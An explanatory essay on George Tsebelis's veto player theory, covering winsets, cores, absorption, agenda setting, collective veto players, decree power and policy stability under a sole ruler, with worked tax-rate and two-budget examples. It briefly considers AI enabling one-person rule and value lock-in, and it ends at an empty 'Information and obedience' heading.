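# Veto players, one-man rule and value lock-in

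## What is a veto player?

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy, such as a law, a tax or a regulation, can change. Veto player theory, which belongs to comparative politics, explains why some governments can change their policies easily and others hardly at all. The theory holds that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and disagree more. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the framework in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and developed it at book length in *Veto Players* (2002). He claims little originality for its individual parts. Montesquieu had already argued in the eighteenth century that the two halves of a legislature check each other because each can refuse what the other wants.

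Tsebelis started from a practical difficulty in comparing political systems. Political scientists of the time mostly compared presidential systems, where voters choose the head of the executive separately, with parliamentary ones, where the government depends on the support of the legislature. They also compared one chamber with two, and two parties with many. But countries combine these features in every possible way. English-speaking scholars often compared the United Kingdom with the United States, but the two differ in regime type, the number of effective chambers, party discipline, bureaucracy and the power of their supreme courts, so any of these could explain a difference in results. Explanations for the collapse of Chile's democracy raised the same problem. Juan Linz blamed the presidential system and Donald Horowitz blamed the rule for electing the president, but it is impossible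 to tell from one country which of them was right. Looking only at presidential systems doesn't help much either, since most of them were in Latin America and resembled each other in many other respects.

Tsebelis avoided this problem by starting with policy rather than institutions. Whatever institutions a country has, a new policy always replaces an older one, and somebody has to agree to the replacement. He therefore compared political systems only by their capacity to produce policy change. This lets us place the United States, with its president, two chambers and two weak parties, on the same scale as Denmark, with its parliamentary government, single chamber and many strong parties.

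### Four terms and a tax rate

The *status quo* is the policy in force before a decision. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change it. An actor's *ideal point* is the policy the actor would choose if it could decide alone.

In *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, Ganghof and Schulze imagine a party that wants a tax rate of 50 per cent (its ideal point) when the law sets it at 40 (the status quo). The theory assumes that an actor judges every proposal by its distance from the ideal point, so this party would accept 45. It would also accept 58, which is closer to 50 than 40 is, but it would refuse 35. If the party is a veto player, its refusal is enough to stop a tax cut, however many others want one.

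Now suppose that the party governs with a partner whose consent is also necessary. If the partner's ideal point is 45, both would gain from any rate between 40 and 50, so they can bargain over a new one. Tsebelis calls this range the winset, meaning the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the partner's ideal point is 30, the partner would veto any rise and the party would veto any cut, so the rate stays at 40 even though neither wants it there.

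The example simplifies how parties behave. A party may object more to a rate that is too high than to one that is too low, even if both are equally far from the rate it prefers. Tsebelis concedes this but replies that a more realistic picture would complicate the presentation without changing the logic. In its pure form, as Ganghof and Schulze explain, the theory also assumes that everyone is fully informed and acts strictly on ideology. The omission of deals across issues is perhaps more serious. A party that dislikes a tax rise may still vote for it in return for a promise about something else. Tsebelis knows that such trades occur but excludes them because, he argues, including them would make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody and systematic analysis hopeless. The theory therefore describes what veto players would accept on the merits of a proposal, and a country where parties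 often trade favours may change its policies more than its number of veto players would suggest.

The last of the four terms, *policy stability*, means the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo, whether or not anyone tries. It differs from government stability, which is how long a cabinet lasts, and regime stability, which is whether the constitutional order survives. Tsebelis argues that these two tend to decrease as policy stability increases. For example, a cabinet that cannot change anything, even when change is urgent, is more likely to fall.

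Stability in this sense is neither good nor bad. People want a system that protects the present policy if they like it and can get rid of it quickly if they don't. Tsebelis's examples are established civil rights, which most of his readers would want to be hard to change, and South Africa under minority rule, where they would have wanted change to be easy.

### Presidents, chambers, parties

Tsebelis calls veto players *institutional* if they owe their position to the constitution. In the United States, for example, a bill needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President. He calls them *partisan* if they owe it to the way parties share power. When two or three parties form a government together, each can usually stop a proposal before it reaches parliament. A leader of the Danish liberals, who sat in such a coalition, said, "We could stop everything we did not like."

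Partisan veto players fit the definition less exactly. When all the institutional veto players agree, the policy changes because the constitution provides for it, but a bill may fail even when every coalition party agrees to it. In Italy, members of parliament used the secret ballot to vote down their own government's bills until the government brought in open voting in 1988. A coalition party's agreement may not be strictly necessary either. Five parties shared power in the Italian governments of the 1980s, although the Christian Democrats and the Socialists had a majority of seats between them. Tsebelis counts the small partners anyway, because a party that is ignored on a serious matter can resign, and then a government has to be formed again. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though the strength of such a veto depends on whether the small party would really give up office over the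 issue.

Veto players of either kind can be individual or collective. A president is an *individual* veto player with one set of preferences. A chamber or a party is a *collective* veto player, which gives or withholds its agreement by a vote, normally by simple majority. A group may not have consistent preferences, since one majority of its members can prefer policy A to policy B, another B to C, and a third C to A. "The ideal point of the Senate" is therefore a simplification, though a useful one.

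Whether a parliament counts as one veto player or several depends on how its majorities form. In a draft article, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If any three parties can pass a law together, and the majority is made up of different parties from week to week, no single party is indispensable and the parliament as a whole is the only veto player. If three parties sign a lasting coalition agreement, each of them becomes a veto player, which makes change harder even though the distribution of seats is the same.

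He finds the opposite change in the European Union. For years the member governments had in practice decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, which made every government a veto player. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, which made the Council one collective veto player. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments that accepted the new rule also wanted the single market, so the rule was not the only cause.

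### Counting in London, Bonn and Washington

Tsebelis counts formal powers to block legislation and disregards prestige. The United Kingdom under a single-party majority has one veto player, the governing party. The House of Lords does not count, because it can only delay most bills for a year and financial bills for a month. The French president does not count for ordinary laws either, despite the office's prestige. When François Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, which needed his signature. Tsebelis recounts that the majority then reintroduced the same measures as ordinary bills, over which Mitterrand had no veto.

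A coalition government has at least as many veto players as it has parties with different positions. For most of the post-war period up to 1995, West Germany and then united Germany were governed by the small Free Democratic Party with either the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats. There were two veto players when the coalition also controlled the Bundesrat, the upper chamber that represents the states, and three when the opposition controlled it, at least for laws that needed the Bundesrat's consent, which by 1995 were more than half. The number of veto players can therefore change without a constitutional amendment, and it can differ between two bills before parliament on the same day.

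The United States is usually counted as having three veto players: the House, the Senate and the President. The President's veto is weaker than the others because two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override it. Counting is harder when one party holds all three. Tsebelis's absorption rule leaves out any veto player who would block nothing that the others don't already block. In 1995 he applied it to the first years of Bill Clinton's presidency, writing that the House, Senate and President agreed on at least some matters and should count as one on those. Early results suggested that deadlock was over, but Clinton's health care plan failed. By 2000 Tsebelis described the three as close together "but not identical", and attributed the failure to the remaining distance between them. The later reading is more convincing. The case also shows that counting veto players requires judgement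 about what people want, and that someone who already knows the outcome may be tempted to choose a count that fits it.

Veto player theory groups Italy with the United States, which no older classification does. Italy had four partisan veto players in 1995 and the United States had three institutional ones, while the United Kingdom had one. Older classifications put the United Kingdom either with the United States, because they share a political culture and each has two big parties, or with Italy, because both have a parliamentary government and in effect one chamber. Tsebelis notes that the theory's grouping matches what people in each country complained about: gridlock in the United States, immobility in Italy, and, in the United Kingdom, policies that each new government reversed. Complaints are weak evidence, but these concern how easily policy changes, which is what the theory tries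 to explain. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, regards the theory as the main competitor to the best-known older scheme, Arend Lijphart's division of democracies into majoritarian and consensus systems.

Chambers, presidents and coalition parties can stop a policy, but so can other actors. Tsebelis mentions courts that review legislation, interest groups that are powerful in their own field, the army in some countries, and individuals in sensitive posts, such as the chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, who obstructed both George H. W. Bush and Clinton. He leaves such actors out of his broad comparisons because they vary so much with the issue and the moment, and he hopes the variations cancel out over many issues and long periods. He adds that anyone who studies a single case must identify all of them. Identifying them is most of the work of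 studying a dictatorship, because the constitution may give only the ruler a veto while colleagues, officers or officials still have ways to stop him.

### Able to change, and changing

Many veto players who disagree can make a large change impossible. A single veto player makes it possible but does not guarantee it. Tsebelis therefore writes that countries with many veto players *will* have policy stability, while countries with one *may* have instability.

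Sweden and Norway show that a government able to change policy may not do so. Socialist parties governed both countries alone for long periods, often without a majority in parliament, and Tsebelis classes such governments, like the British ones, as having a single veto player. Yet policy did not change abruptly. He suggests that the socialists may not have wanted to alter policies they had made themselves, but insists that they could have. In Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, policy largely stayed the same even when power passed between the Conservatives and Labour. The parties' programmes were so alike that people coined a word for the similarity, Butskellism, from the names of a leading politician on each side. In Japan, by contrast, the Liberal Democrats won every election for decades, and policy changed because the ruling party had changed its mind.

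This asymmetry makes the theory harder to test than it looks. A large policy change that a genuine veto player opposed and failed to stop would count against the theory, but a long period without policy change under a single veto player would not, since the ruler or ruling party may have been content. For the same reason, the age of a system's laws is not a reliable measure of its stability, since a law may be old because nobody can change it or because the one party that could change it likes it.

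In the democracies described so far, "one veto player" means a party. A party has many members, its leaders can lose their posts, and voters can replace it with a rival. In principle, the one veto player could instead be a single human being whose consent is both necessary and sufficient for any change. Tsebelis gives that case one paragraph in 1995, with a dictator as his first example. Actual dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, which gives those people some power over the dictator. If AI systems could do that work instead, one person might really be the only veto player. That person could change any policy at any moment, and every policy would depend on what that person happened to value. It is unclear whether such a society would be unusually free to change course or unusually likely to have its values fixed for a very long time, which writers on the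 subject call value lock-in.

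## Why do more veto players, further apart, make policy harder to change?

Tsebelis derives his theory's main predictions from geometry. If policies are points and a veto player always prefers the policy closer to its ideal point, we can work out on paper which changes a given set of veto players would accept.

He also uses a second set of policies, the *core*, which contains every policy that the veto players could not agree to replace if it were the present policy, because any change would hurt at least one of them. The core depends only on what the veto players want, whereas the winset also depends on the present policy. If the present policy lies in the core, the winset is empty and nothing changes.

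The model assumes that ideal points stay fixed during the decision and that everyone knows them. It also assumes that veto players care only about policy. Ganghof and Schulze (2015) explain in *Vetospieler und Institutionen* that this means nobody can compensate a party for a tax law it dislikes by giving it an extra ministry. A party can accept a loss on one policy in return for a gain on another, but only if the model treats both as parts of the same decision.

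### One tax rate

The two coalition partners who want tax rates of 30 and 50 per cent cannot agree to change a rate of 40, or any other rate within that range, so the range is the core.

If the rate is 60, both partners want to lower it. The partner whose ideal rate is 30 would accept anything between 0 and 60, and the partner whose ideal rate is 50 would accept anything between 40 and 60. A veto player's range always runs from the status quo to the point equally far on the other side of its ideal point. The winset is the overlap, 40 to 60, because the partner at 50 would veto a deeper cut. When all the veto players want to move in the same direction, the winset is the range of the one closest to the status quo.

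With the current rate at 60, a third veto player at 45 would accept anything between 30 and 60. That range includes everything the other two could agree on, so the third player is absorbed, meaning its veto makes no difference. A third veto player at 70 would accept only rates between 60 and 80, none of which the other two want. The winset is then empty, and the core stretches from 30 to 70. Both cases have three veto players, but policy can move by up to 20 points in the first and not at all in the second.

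When there is only one dimension, the distance between veto players matters more than their number, because the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest and the players in between don't affect it. A hundred veto players with ideal points spread from 30 to 50 would protect the same rates as two players at 30 and 50. Two players at 10 and 90 would protect every rate from 10 to 90.

However, greater distance between veto players does not always make policy harder to change. Veto players at 20 and 45 are further apart than veto players at 30 and 50. Yet from a rate of 60, the first pair can agree on anything down to 30, while the second can agree only down to 40, because both players in the first pair are further from the status quo. Tsebelis's more specific result is that if one veto player stays where it is and the other moves directly away from it, the winset cannot grow.

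The example also assumes that the old rate stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. This is usually true of laws, but Tsebelis concedes that "default outcome" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". Suppose the tax expires at the end of the year unless the partners renew it. The default is then zero, and the partners at 30 and 50 would both prefer any rate up to 60 to no tax. They could not agree to change a permanent rate of 40, but they would have to negotiate over a temporary one. How long a policy lasts may therefore depend on both who can veto a change and whether the policy continues without being renewed.

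### Two policies at once

Governments often decide several matters together. Tsebelis's example is a legislature that sets the budgets for defence and social security, so each possible decision is a point on a plane. The policies that a veto player prefers to the status quo fill a circle around its ideal point, whose edge passes through the status quo. The winset is the area where the circles of all the veto players overlap.

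Let the status quo be (2,2), where each number is the level of one budget relative to some baseline. A veto player at (0,0) is about 2.83 units away, so its circle has an area of 25.1. If it is the only veto player, the winset is this whole circle. Adding a veto player at (4,0), equally far from the status quo, shrinks the winset to a narrow lens between (2,2) and (2,−2), with an area of 4.6. A third at (2,4) wants to raise the second budget, which the other two want to cut. Its circle touches the lens only at the status quo, so nothing can change. If the third veto player is at (2,0) instead, its circle contains the whole lens and the winset is still 4.6.

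| Veto players | Area of the winset | Core |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 25.1 | the point (0,0) |
| (0,0) and (4,0) | 4.6 | the line between them |
| (0,0), (4,0) and (2,0) | 4.6 | the same line |
| (0,0), (4,0) and (2,4) | 0 | the triangle between them, which contains (2,2) |

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because a policy has to lie inside every circle and another circle can only exclude policies. As Tsebelis puts it, the winset with one more veto player is a subset of the winset without it. This follows almost directly from the definition of a veto player, so it holds for any number of dimensions and would hold even if the circles had some other shape. The result is weaker than the slogan that more veto players mean more stability, because an extra veto player may change nothing, as with the one at (2,0).

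A new veto player inside the core of the existing ones will accept whatever they all accept. The line halfway between a proposal and the status quo separates everyone who prefers the proposal from everyone who prefers the status quo. If two veto players are on the proposal's side, so is everyone located between them. If three are, so is everyone inside the triangle they form. Tsebelis proves this general form of his absorption rule for any number of dimensions.

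The rule also explains why greater distance between veto players makes policy harder to change. When one veto player moves directly away from another, its old position lies between its new position and the other player's. The pair therefore blocks every change that the player would have blocked from its old position.

A veto player outside the core may make no difference to one decision and still matter for others. Suppose a party that wants a tax rate of 20 joins coalition partners that want 30 and 50. If the current rate is 60, the new party changes nothing, since the partner that wants 50 still determines how far the rate can fall. But if the current rate is 25, the original partners could have agreed to raise it, and the new party will veto any increase. We can be sure that a veto player will never matter only if we know it is inside the core of the others.

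### How much can change?

Two veto players in two dimensions can nearly always agree on some change, since the core is only a line and the status quo is unlikely to lie on it. But they may only be able to agree on a small one. If the status quo were (2,0.1) instead of (2,2), the winset of the players at (0,0) and (4,0) would have an area of less than 0.001.

Tsebelis measures policy stability by the size of the winset, the set of policies that can defeat the status quo, and not only by whether it is empty. The size matters because a larger winset leaves the status quo more exposed to change and is more likely to include a policy that satisfies some outside constraint, such as a treaty. A small winset permits only small changes even when changing a law takes no effort, and when it does take effort, nobody will bother with a tiny improvement.

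The last of these reasons is only partly true, because a winset can be long and thin. In the example, adding the veto player at (4,0) cut the winset's area by more than four-fifths, but the furthest acceptable policy was still almost 4 units from the status quo, compared with 5.7 before. The area alone is therefore a misleading measure of how far policy could move, as opposed to how many alternatives there are.

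When three veto players surround the status quo, one of them can change its mind without any effect on policy. If the player at (2,4) moved to (2,5), the status quo of (2,2) would still be inside the triangle. But if someone at (2,0) replaced that player, all three would prefer any policy inside the lens, which has an area of 4.6, to the status quo. Tsebelis warns that this kind of deadlock depends on the number of dimensions, because the more matters a decision covers, the more veto players it takes to block every change. In one dimension, two are enough. Three can enclose an area but not a volume, so if the decision also covered a third budget, they would usually find some change they all preferred.

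Researchers often don't know where the status quo is. A new law on workplace safety may replace parts of several older laws on compensation, health care and maternity leave, and nobody can say which of them count as the status quo until the bill exists. Ganghof and Schulze recommend using the size of the core in such cases, since a larger core is more likely to contain the status quo, though they call this a rough estimate and a second-best option.

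They also point out that the circles are correct only if every veto player gives the two dimensions equal weight. A party that cares twice as much about defence as about social security would accept a larger loss on social security for a smaller gain on defence. Such differences can make agreement easier or harder, so the areas in the table would change, but an extra veto still couldn't enlarge a winset.

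A stronger veto can also make policy harder to change, even if the number of veto players stays the same. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, describe presidents who can reject one part of a bill and sign the rest. A president at (0,0) with this power would let a whole package through only if it improved both budgets from the president's point of view, so the set of acceptable policies shrinks from a circle with an area of 25.1 to a square with an area of 16. The president would no longer accept packages in which the legislature makes one budget worse for the president in return for making the other better.

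### Who makes the offer?

The winset contains the policies the veto players could agree on. Which one they choose depends partly on the *agenda setter*, the actor who chooses the proposal that the other veto players must accept or reject. In the simplest case, the agenda setter makes a single offer, and the old policy stays if anyone refuses it.

In the earlier example, the tax rate is 60 percent and the two veto players prefer 30 and 50. If the player who prefers 50 makes the proposal, it will propose 50, and the other will accept because 50 is closer to 30 than 60 is. If the player who prefers 30 makes the proposal, it will propose a rate just above 40, the lowest the other will accept. Either player therefore gets a rate about 10 percentage points closer to its preference by making the proposal itself.

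If the player at 50 moves to 55, the winset shrinks from 20 points to 10, because that player now rejects rates below 50. The player at 30 would propose about 50 and the player at 55 would propose 55, so the advantage falls to 5 points. If the player at 55 moves to 60, it is content with the present rate, so it doesn't matter who makes the offer. Tsebelis concludes that agenda setting matters less as policy stability rises. An agenda setter can only choose among policies that the others would accept, and more or stronger vetoes leave fewer of them.

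Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature is the agenda setter in lawmaking, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems the government usually has this role, even though parliament can in theory amend the government's bills. Each system is therefore named after the actor that usually has less control over the legislative agenda. Tsebelis cites American presidents' repeated requests for the power to veto single items as a sign that they have less influence over legislation than Congress does.

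Referendums can give an agenda setter much more power. If a president alone can choose a question to put to the voters, and their answer overrides ordinary legislation, the president can bypass the usual veto players, such as the chambers and parties that could block a bill, and needs only a majority of the electorate. The voters can still refuse, as they did when Charles de Gaulle lost a referendum in 1969.

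Agenda setters are probably weaker in reality than in the model. Ganghof and Schulze observe that true take-it-or-leave-it offers are not very common, and they doubt that a veto player would accept a proposal that brings it almost nothing while handing its rival a great success. A party competing for votes may demand a minimum gain before it agrees. If the player at 50 insists on a rate at least 5 points closer to its ideal than the status quo of 60, it will accept only rates between 45 and 55. The player at 30 then has to offer 45 instead of 40, and the winset is half as wide. Rivals may misjudge this demand because it is harder to observe than a party's position on tax, so negotiations can fail even though agreement is possible in the model. Assuming that veto players care only about policy therefore tends to exaggerate both how much policy can change and how much the agenda setter gains.

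### When a veto player is a group

So far each veto player has had a single ideal point, but parliaments and parties have many members, and different majorities may support different proposals. This matters little when policy varies along only one dimension. If five members want tax rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and decide by simple majority, the member at 50 is always on the winning side, so the group accepts exactly what that member accepts. *Veto Games* uses the same property to reduce the United States Congress to three members, and eventually to two, whose votes are pivotal under the relevant rules.

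With two dimensions there may be no such member. Suppose that the three people at (0,0), (4,0) and (2,4) sit on a committee that decides by majority. Any two of them can now change the status quo of (2,2), which the three could not change when each had a veto. The pair at (0,0) and (4,0) can agree on any point inside the lens of area 4.6, and each of the other pairs has a smaller lens of about 0.4, so the winset has a total area of about 5.4.

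Tsebelis borrows a measure called the *yolk* to compare groups of any size. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line that has a majority of the members on each side, counting members on the line as being on both sides. It is small when the group behaves almost like one person at its centre. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo is within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. For a single person, *r* is zero, and the limit is the familiar circle of radius *d*. The committee's yolk has a radius of about 1.24 and its centre is about 0.76 from the status quo, so no majority would accept a policy more than about 3.24 from the centre. The far tip of the largest lens, at (2,−2), is exactly at that limit.

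A divided group tends to have a larger yolk, and hence a larger circle within which its winset must lie. Tsebelis infers that policy stability falls when the members of a collective veto player disagree more. Unlike disagreement between veto players, disagreement within a group that votes by majority gives a proposer more possible majorities to work with. Tsebelis's result is weaker than those on number and distance because it concerns the circle, not the winset itself. For the committee, the circle has an area of about 33, six times that of the winset.

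The distance between legislators and the size of the legislature can each make policy easier or harder to change. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga point out that legislators who are further apart make the yolk larger, which favours change, but may also make the present policy more likely to lie in the core of the whole system, which prevents change. A larger legislature tends to have a smaller yolk, which makes change harder, but a simple majority is a smaller share of its members, which makes change easier. A simple majority is both members of a committee of two, two-thirds of a committee of three, and 51 per cent of a chamber of a hundred.

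A higher voting threshold reverses the effect of cohesion, so disagreement inside the group makes change harder, because a proposal needs support from nearly everyone. If four of the five members at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 must agree, they can't change any rate from 30 to 70. If the members were at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the only rates they couldn't change would be those from 45 to 55. If all five must agree, every member is a veto player.

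The voting threshold alone can make a large difference. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, counted the coalitions of governments that could pass a law in the European Union's Council of Ministers. Under the Treaty of Nice, only 3.6 per cent of possible coalitions among 25 members were large enough. A proposed constitution with a simpler rule would have raised the figure to 22.5 per cent, and the compromise the governments adopted in 2004 put it at about 10 per cent. The count treats every coalition as equally likely, although governments with similar aims will band together far more often than others. Tsebelis admits this and says he lacked the data to do better. The figures therefore measure how demanding the rules are, and only indirectly how often the Council could act.

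The effective threshold may also be higher than the official one. If a proposal needs the votes of half of all members and a third of them are absent, it needs three-quarters of those present. In the United States Senate, 41 senators can usually prevent a vote on a bill that 59 support. A party that opposes everything has a similar effect, since all the votes for a change must come from the other parties.

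These refinements are hard to use. Ganghof and Schulze note that researchers seldom know what individual members want. They add that cohesion depends on how far apart the members are, how they are spread across the policy space, and the group's voting rule. Voting records don't solve the problem, because members who vote together may be obeying their leaders rather than agreeing. The number of veto players and the distance between them are much easier to estimate, which may be why cohesion matters more in the theory than in most of its applications.

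### When one person's consent is enough

All these results assume that change needs several people's consent. But some rules let one actor change a policy alone, as when a president can issue decrees that take effect without the legislature's approval. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga call this actor *decisive*. Policy can't change without a veto player's consent, but that consent isn't enough by itself. A decisive player's consent is enough, but policy can also change without it. A dictator's consent is both necessary and sufficient.

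Without a decisive player, a policy must satisfy every veto player, so the winset is the overlap of their circles, and adding a veto player can never enlarge it. Satisfying one decisive player is enough, so adding one brings that player's whole circle into the winset and can never shrink it. If the veto player at (0,0) in the earlier example gains the power to rule by decree, the winset grows from the lens of 4.6 back to at least 25.1, even though the player at (4,0) can still block ordinary laws.

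Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga simulated presidential systems on a grid of 2,500 possible policies to see how these powers interact. Decree power proved critical to policy stability, while the number of parties had inconsistent effects. The simulation shows what the theory's assumptions imply but does not test them against real governments. It suggests that counting vetoes is not enough to judge how stable policy will be when someone can act without the veto holders' consent. Two decisive players can also reverse each other's decisions. For example, a president can change a policy by decree and a large legislative majority can change it back. A sole ruler, whose consent is both necessary and sufficient, has no such rival and no other veto player to satisfy.

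## What happens to policy when one ruler holds the only veto?

When there is only one veto player, the core shrinks to that player's ideal point. Suppose a sole ruler wants a tax rate of 50 per cent and the law sets it at 60. The ruler prefers any rate between 40 and 60 to the current one, needs nobody's agreement, and will choose 50. The ruler can still change the rate after that but has no reason to, because every alternative is worse for the ruler. The winset is therefore empty, and the rate stays at 50.

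In one paragraph of his 1995 article, Tsebelis writes that the status quo follows the position of the single decision maker. It changes if that person comes to prefer another policy or if somebody else takes over. Events can also upset a policy, because rulers usually want a result, such as cheap bread, and a subsidy that used to produce it may stop working. Otherwise, the policy stays the same. Policy under a sole ruler is therefore as stable as the ruler's preferences, and laws may go unchanged for decades even though the government could change any of them overnight.

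### A contented ruler and a deadlocked parliament

The size of the winset, Tsebelis's usual measure of policy stability, doesn't distinguish a sole ruler who already has their preferred policy from gridlock among several veto players. In the earlier example with two budgets, a sole ruler at (0,0) who inherits a status quo of (2,2) has a winset with an area of 25.1. Once the ruler has moved policy to (0,0), the area is zero. It is also zero when veto players at (0,0), (4,0) and (2,4) surround the status quo and block every change.

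One-man rule and deadlock differ when someone's preferences shift. If a sole ruler's ideal point moves by one unit, the winset grows to 3.1 and policy also moves by one unit. In a deadlock, a shift by one veto player may have no effect. If two veto players want tax rates of 30 and 70 and the rate is 50, the first could gradually come to want 49 and the rate would still be 50. A sole ruler who went from wanting 50 to wanting 49 would change the rate to 49.

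The size of the core captures this difference, since the core is 40 points wide with the two veto players and has no width with the sole ruler. The winset shows what could change today, while the core better indicates how well policy would survive a change in what people want.

If preferences and circumstances never change and nobody leaves office, the number of veto players has no effect on how long policies last. Several veto players may agree on one adjustment when they take office. Their agenda setter will propose the policy it likes best among those the others would accept. That policy must be in the core, because if they all preferred another policy, the agenda setter would have proposed it instead. After this adjustment, policy stays the same whether there is one veto player or ten. One-man rule therefore makes policy more changeable only if the ruler leaves office or his preferences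 or circumstances change.

### How far does Tsebelis go?

Tsebelis claims only that countries with a single veto player may have unstable policies, not that sole rulers change policy often. In his 2002 book he compares institutions to shells, because the outcomes they produce depend on who occupies them. When one person holds the only veto, we can't predict the tax rate, or when it will change, without knowing what that person wants.

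The single decision maker in Tsebelis's 1995 article need not be a dictator. A party leader can also fill the role, either through personal charisma where there is only one party or because the party's members reliably vote together. He describes decisions as "delegated" to these leaders. People who delegate a decision can often take it back, so his condition that the leader remains the decision maker matters a great deal.

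Tsebelis distinguishes democracies from dictatorships by their greater competition over who sets the agenda, not by their number of veto players. He argues that this competition pulls successful politicians towards the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. A sole ruler faces no such competition, so nothing in the theory keeps the ruler's ideal point close to anyone else's.

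Applying that one paragraph to a person who controls every policy in a country for decades extends his theory. So does comparing how long policies would last under one veto player and under several. Both extensions seem to follow from his assumptions, but the basic model has no timescale. It identifies which changes veto players would accept, but not how soon or how often they will make them.

### A change of rulers

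An invented example shows how much turnover matters. Suppose the tax rate is 50 and all the veto players leave office together. Each successor's ideal rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others. The successors can agree on a change only if they all want a higher rate or all want a lower one. With *n* veto players, each of these outcomes has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the probability that policy can change is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

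| Veto players | Probability that policy can change | Average change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 points |
| 2 | 1/2 | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.5 points |

The averages include cases in which nothing changes. They also assume that the successor closest to 50 makes the proposal and so gets its own ideal rate. If the other of two veto players makes the proposal, the average change is 12.5 points instead of 8.3, which is still half the average change under a sole ruler.

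The sole ruler's average change of 25 points applies only to the first succession, when the rate starts at 50, the middle of the scale. Later rulers inherit whatever rate their predecessor wanted, which may be near one end, so they change it by 33 points on average. One new ruler in five would set the rate below 10 or above 90, compared with a one-in-fifty chance of moving from 50 to such a rate when there are two veto players and the more moderate one makes the proposal.

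Several veto players protect a rate of 50 better than any other rate, because their successors are as likely to want a lower rate as a higher one. If the rate were 90, most successors would want to lower it. If all the veto players were replaced, the probability of change would then be 0.82 with two of them and 0.59 with five, so even five vetoes would give an extreme policy little protection.

The results also depend on how the successors come to power. A sole ruler can limit change by picking a like-minded heir. If the heir's ideal rate is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 points of the ruler's own, the average change is 5 points instead of 33. An election may weaken the effect of having three vetoes by bringing like-minded people into all three offices at once. They would then act almost as one veto player, and the probability of change would be close to 1 instead of 1/4.

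Veto players don't usually all leave together, which further favours the status quo. Suppose three of them want rates of 40, 55 and 60 and the present rate is 50. Replacing the one who wants 55 has no effect, whoever the successor is, because the other two still want to move the rate in opposite directions. Tsebelis says that replacing one veto player matters less the more of them there are, and matters only if the new one wants something different. A president with a new agenda, such as Ronald Reagan, may change a good deal, while one whose agenda resembles his predecessor's, as Tsebelis says of Jimmy Carter, may change little. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), he hypothesizes that a government will pass more significant laws the further its ideology is from its predecessor's.

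A long reign can keep a policy in place for as long as several veto players would, or longer. If three veto players leave together every ten years, a rate of 50 will last 40 years on average before their successors can agree to change it. It will last just as long under a sole ruler who wants 50, reigns for 40 years and never changes their mind, and twice as long if that ruler reigns for 80.

The freedom to change policy might lengthen a sole ruler's reign. Tsebelis argues that a government or regime that cannot produce change may have to give way to another. A sole ruler can make any policy change that would solve a crisis, and so might avoid being overthrown. If so, low policy stability would help keep in office the person whose preferences determine every policy. This doesn't strictly follow from Tsebelis's argument, since a ruler who can change any policy may still choose badly or lose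 power in other ways.

### The price of bread

So far the veto players have cared about the policy itself. If they care about its results instead, a sole ruler may have to keep changing policy to keep the results the same.

Suppose a ruler wants a loaf of bread to cost 50 coins and has set a subsidy that achieves this. When a bad harvest raises the price to 65, the ruler raises the subsidy until bread costs 50 again. If there were instead two veto players, one who wanted a price of 30 and one who wanted 70, they couldn't agree to change the subsidy, because 65 is still between their ideal prices. If the price rose to 80, both would want to lower it, but the player who wanted 70 would refuse anything below 60. With two veto players, the law changes less than it would under the sole ruler, but people pay more for bread.

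According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the predominant view is that countries with more veto players are better able to commit to a policy but less able to adapt it. The bread example fits this pattern, but whether the sole ruler's policy seems unstable depends on what we measure. The law changes more often under the ruler than under the two veto players, but the price of bread is steadier. A ruler can therefore change the law often while pursuing the same aim throughout.

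A rapid response may not always be desirable. Tsebelis gives the example of a rise in the price of oil. It can damage growth in a country that was doing well, and the government there should be able to act quickly. In a country that produces oil, the same rise is a windfall, and it may be better if the government cannot easily interfere. If a sole ruler governs the oil-producing country, policy stays the same only if the ruler chooses not to change it.

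### Does a ruler have one ideal point?

The argument assumes that the ruler has a single ideal point. This is easier to believe of a person than of a parliament, whose majorities can contradict each other, but one person's preferences can conflict in a similar way. A ruler might judge three policies by their effects on security, wealth and prestige, and prefer whichever of two policies does better on at least two of these counts. Suppose the policies rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on security; B, C, A on wealth; and C, A, B on prestige. The ruler will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and could keep switching policies without any change in values.

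If a ruler's preferences ran in a circle, the core would be empty. The ruler would always prefer some other policy to the current one, so no policy would be secure. A ruler who considers how much each policy gains or loses on each count, and weighs these consistently, would avoid the problem. Few rulers seem likely to keep changing policy in this way for long on a matter they cared about, but one who listens to whichever adviser spoke last might.

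A more common problem is that rulers don't have a precise preference about everything. A ruler with strong views on the army may have none on fishing quotas, and would leave any reasonable quota in place. The core on that matter is a wide range instead of a point, and what happens within it depends on officials or habit. Changing a law also takes time and effort. If the ruler thinks a change is worth making only when it brings the tax rate at least 5 points closer to an ideal of 50, the ruler will leave any rate between 45 and 55 alone. A sole ruler's policies would therefore be somewhat more stable than the simple model implies, especially on minor matters.

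### Information and obedience

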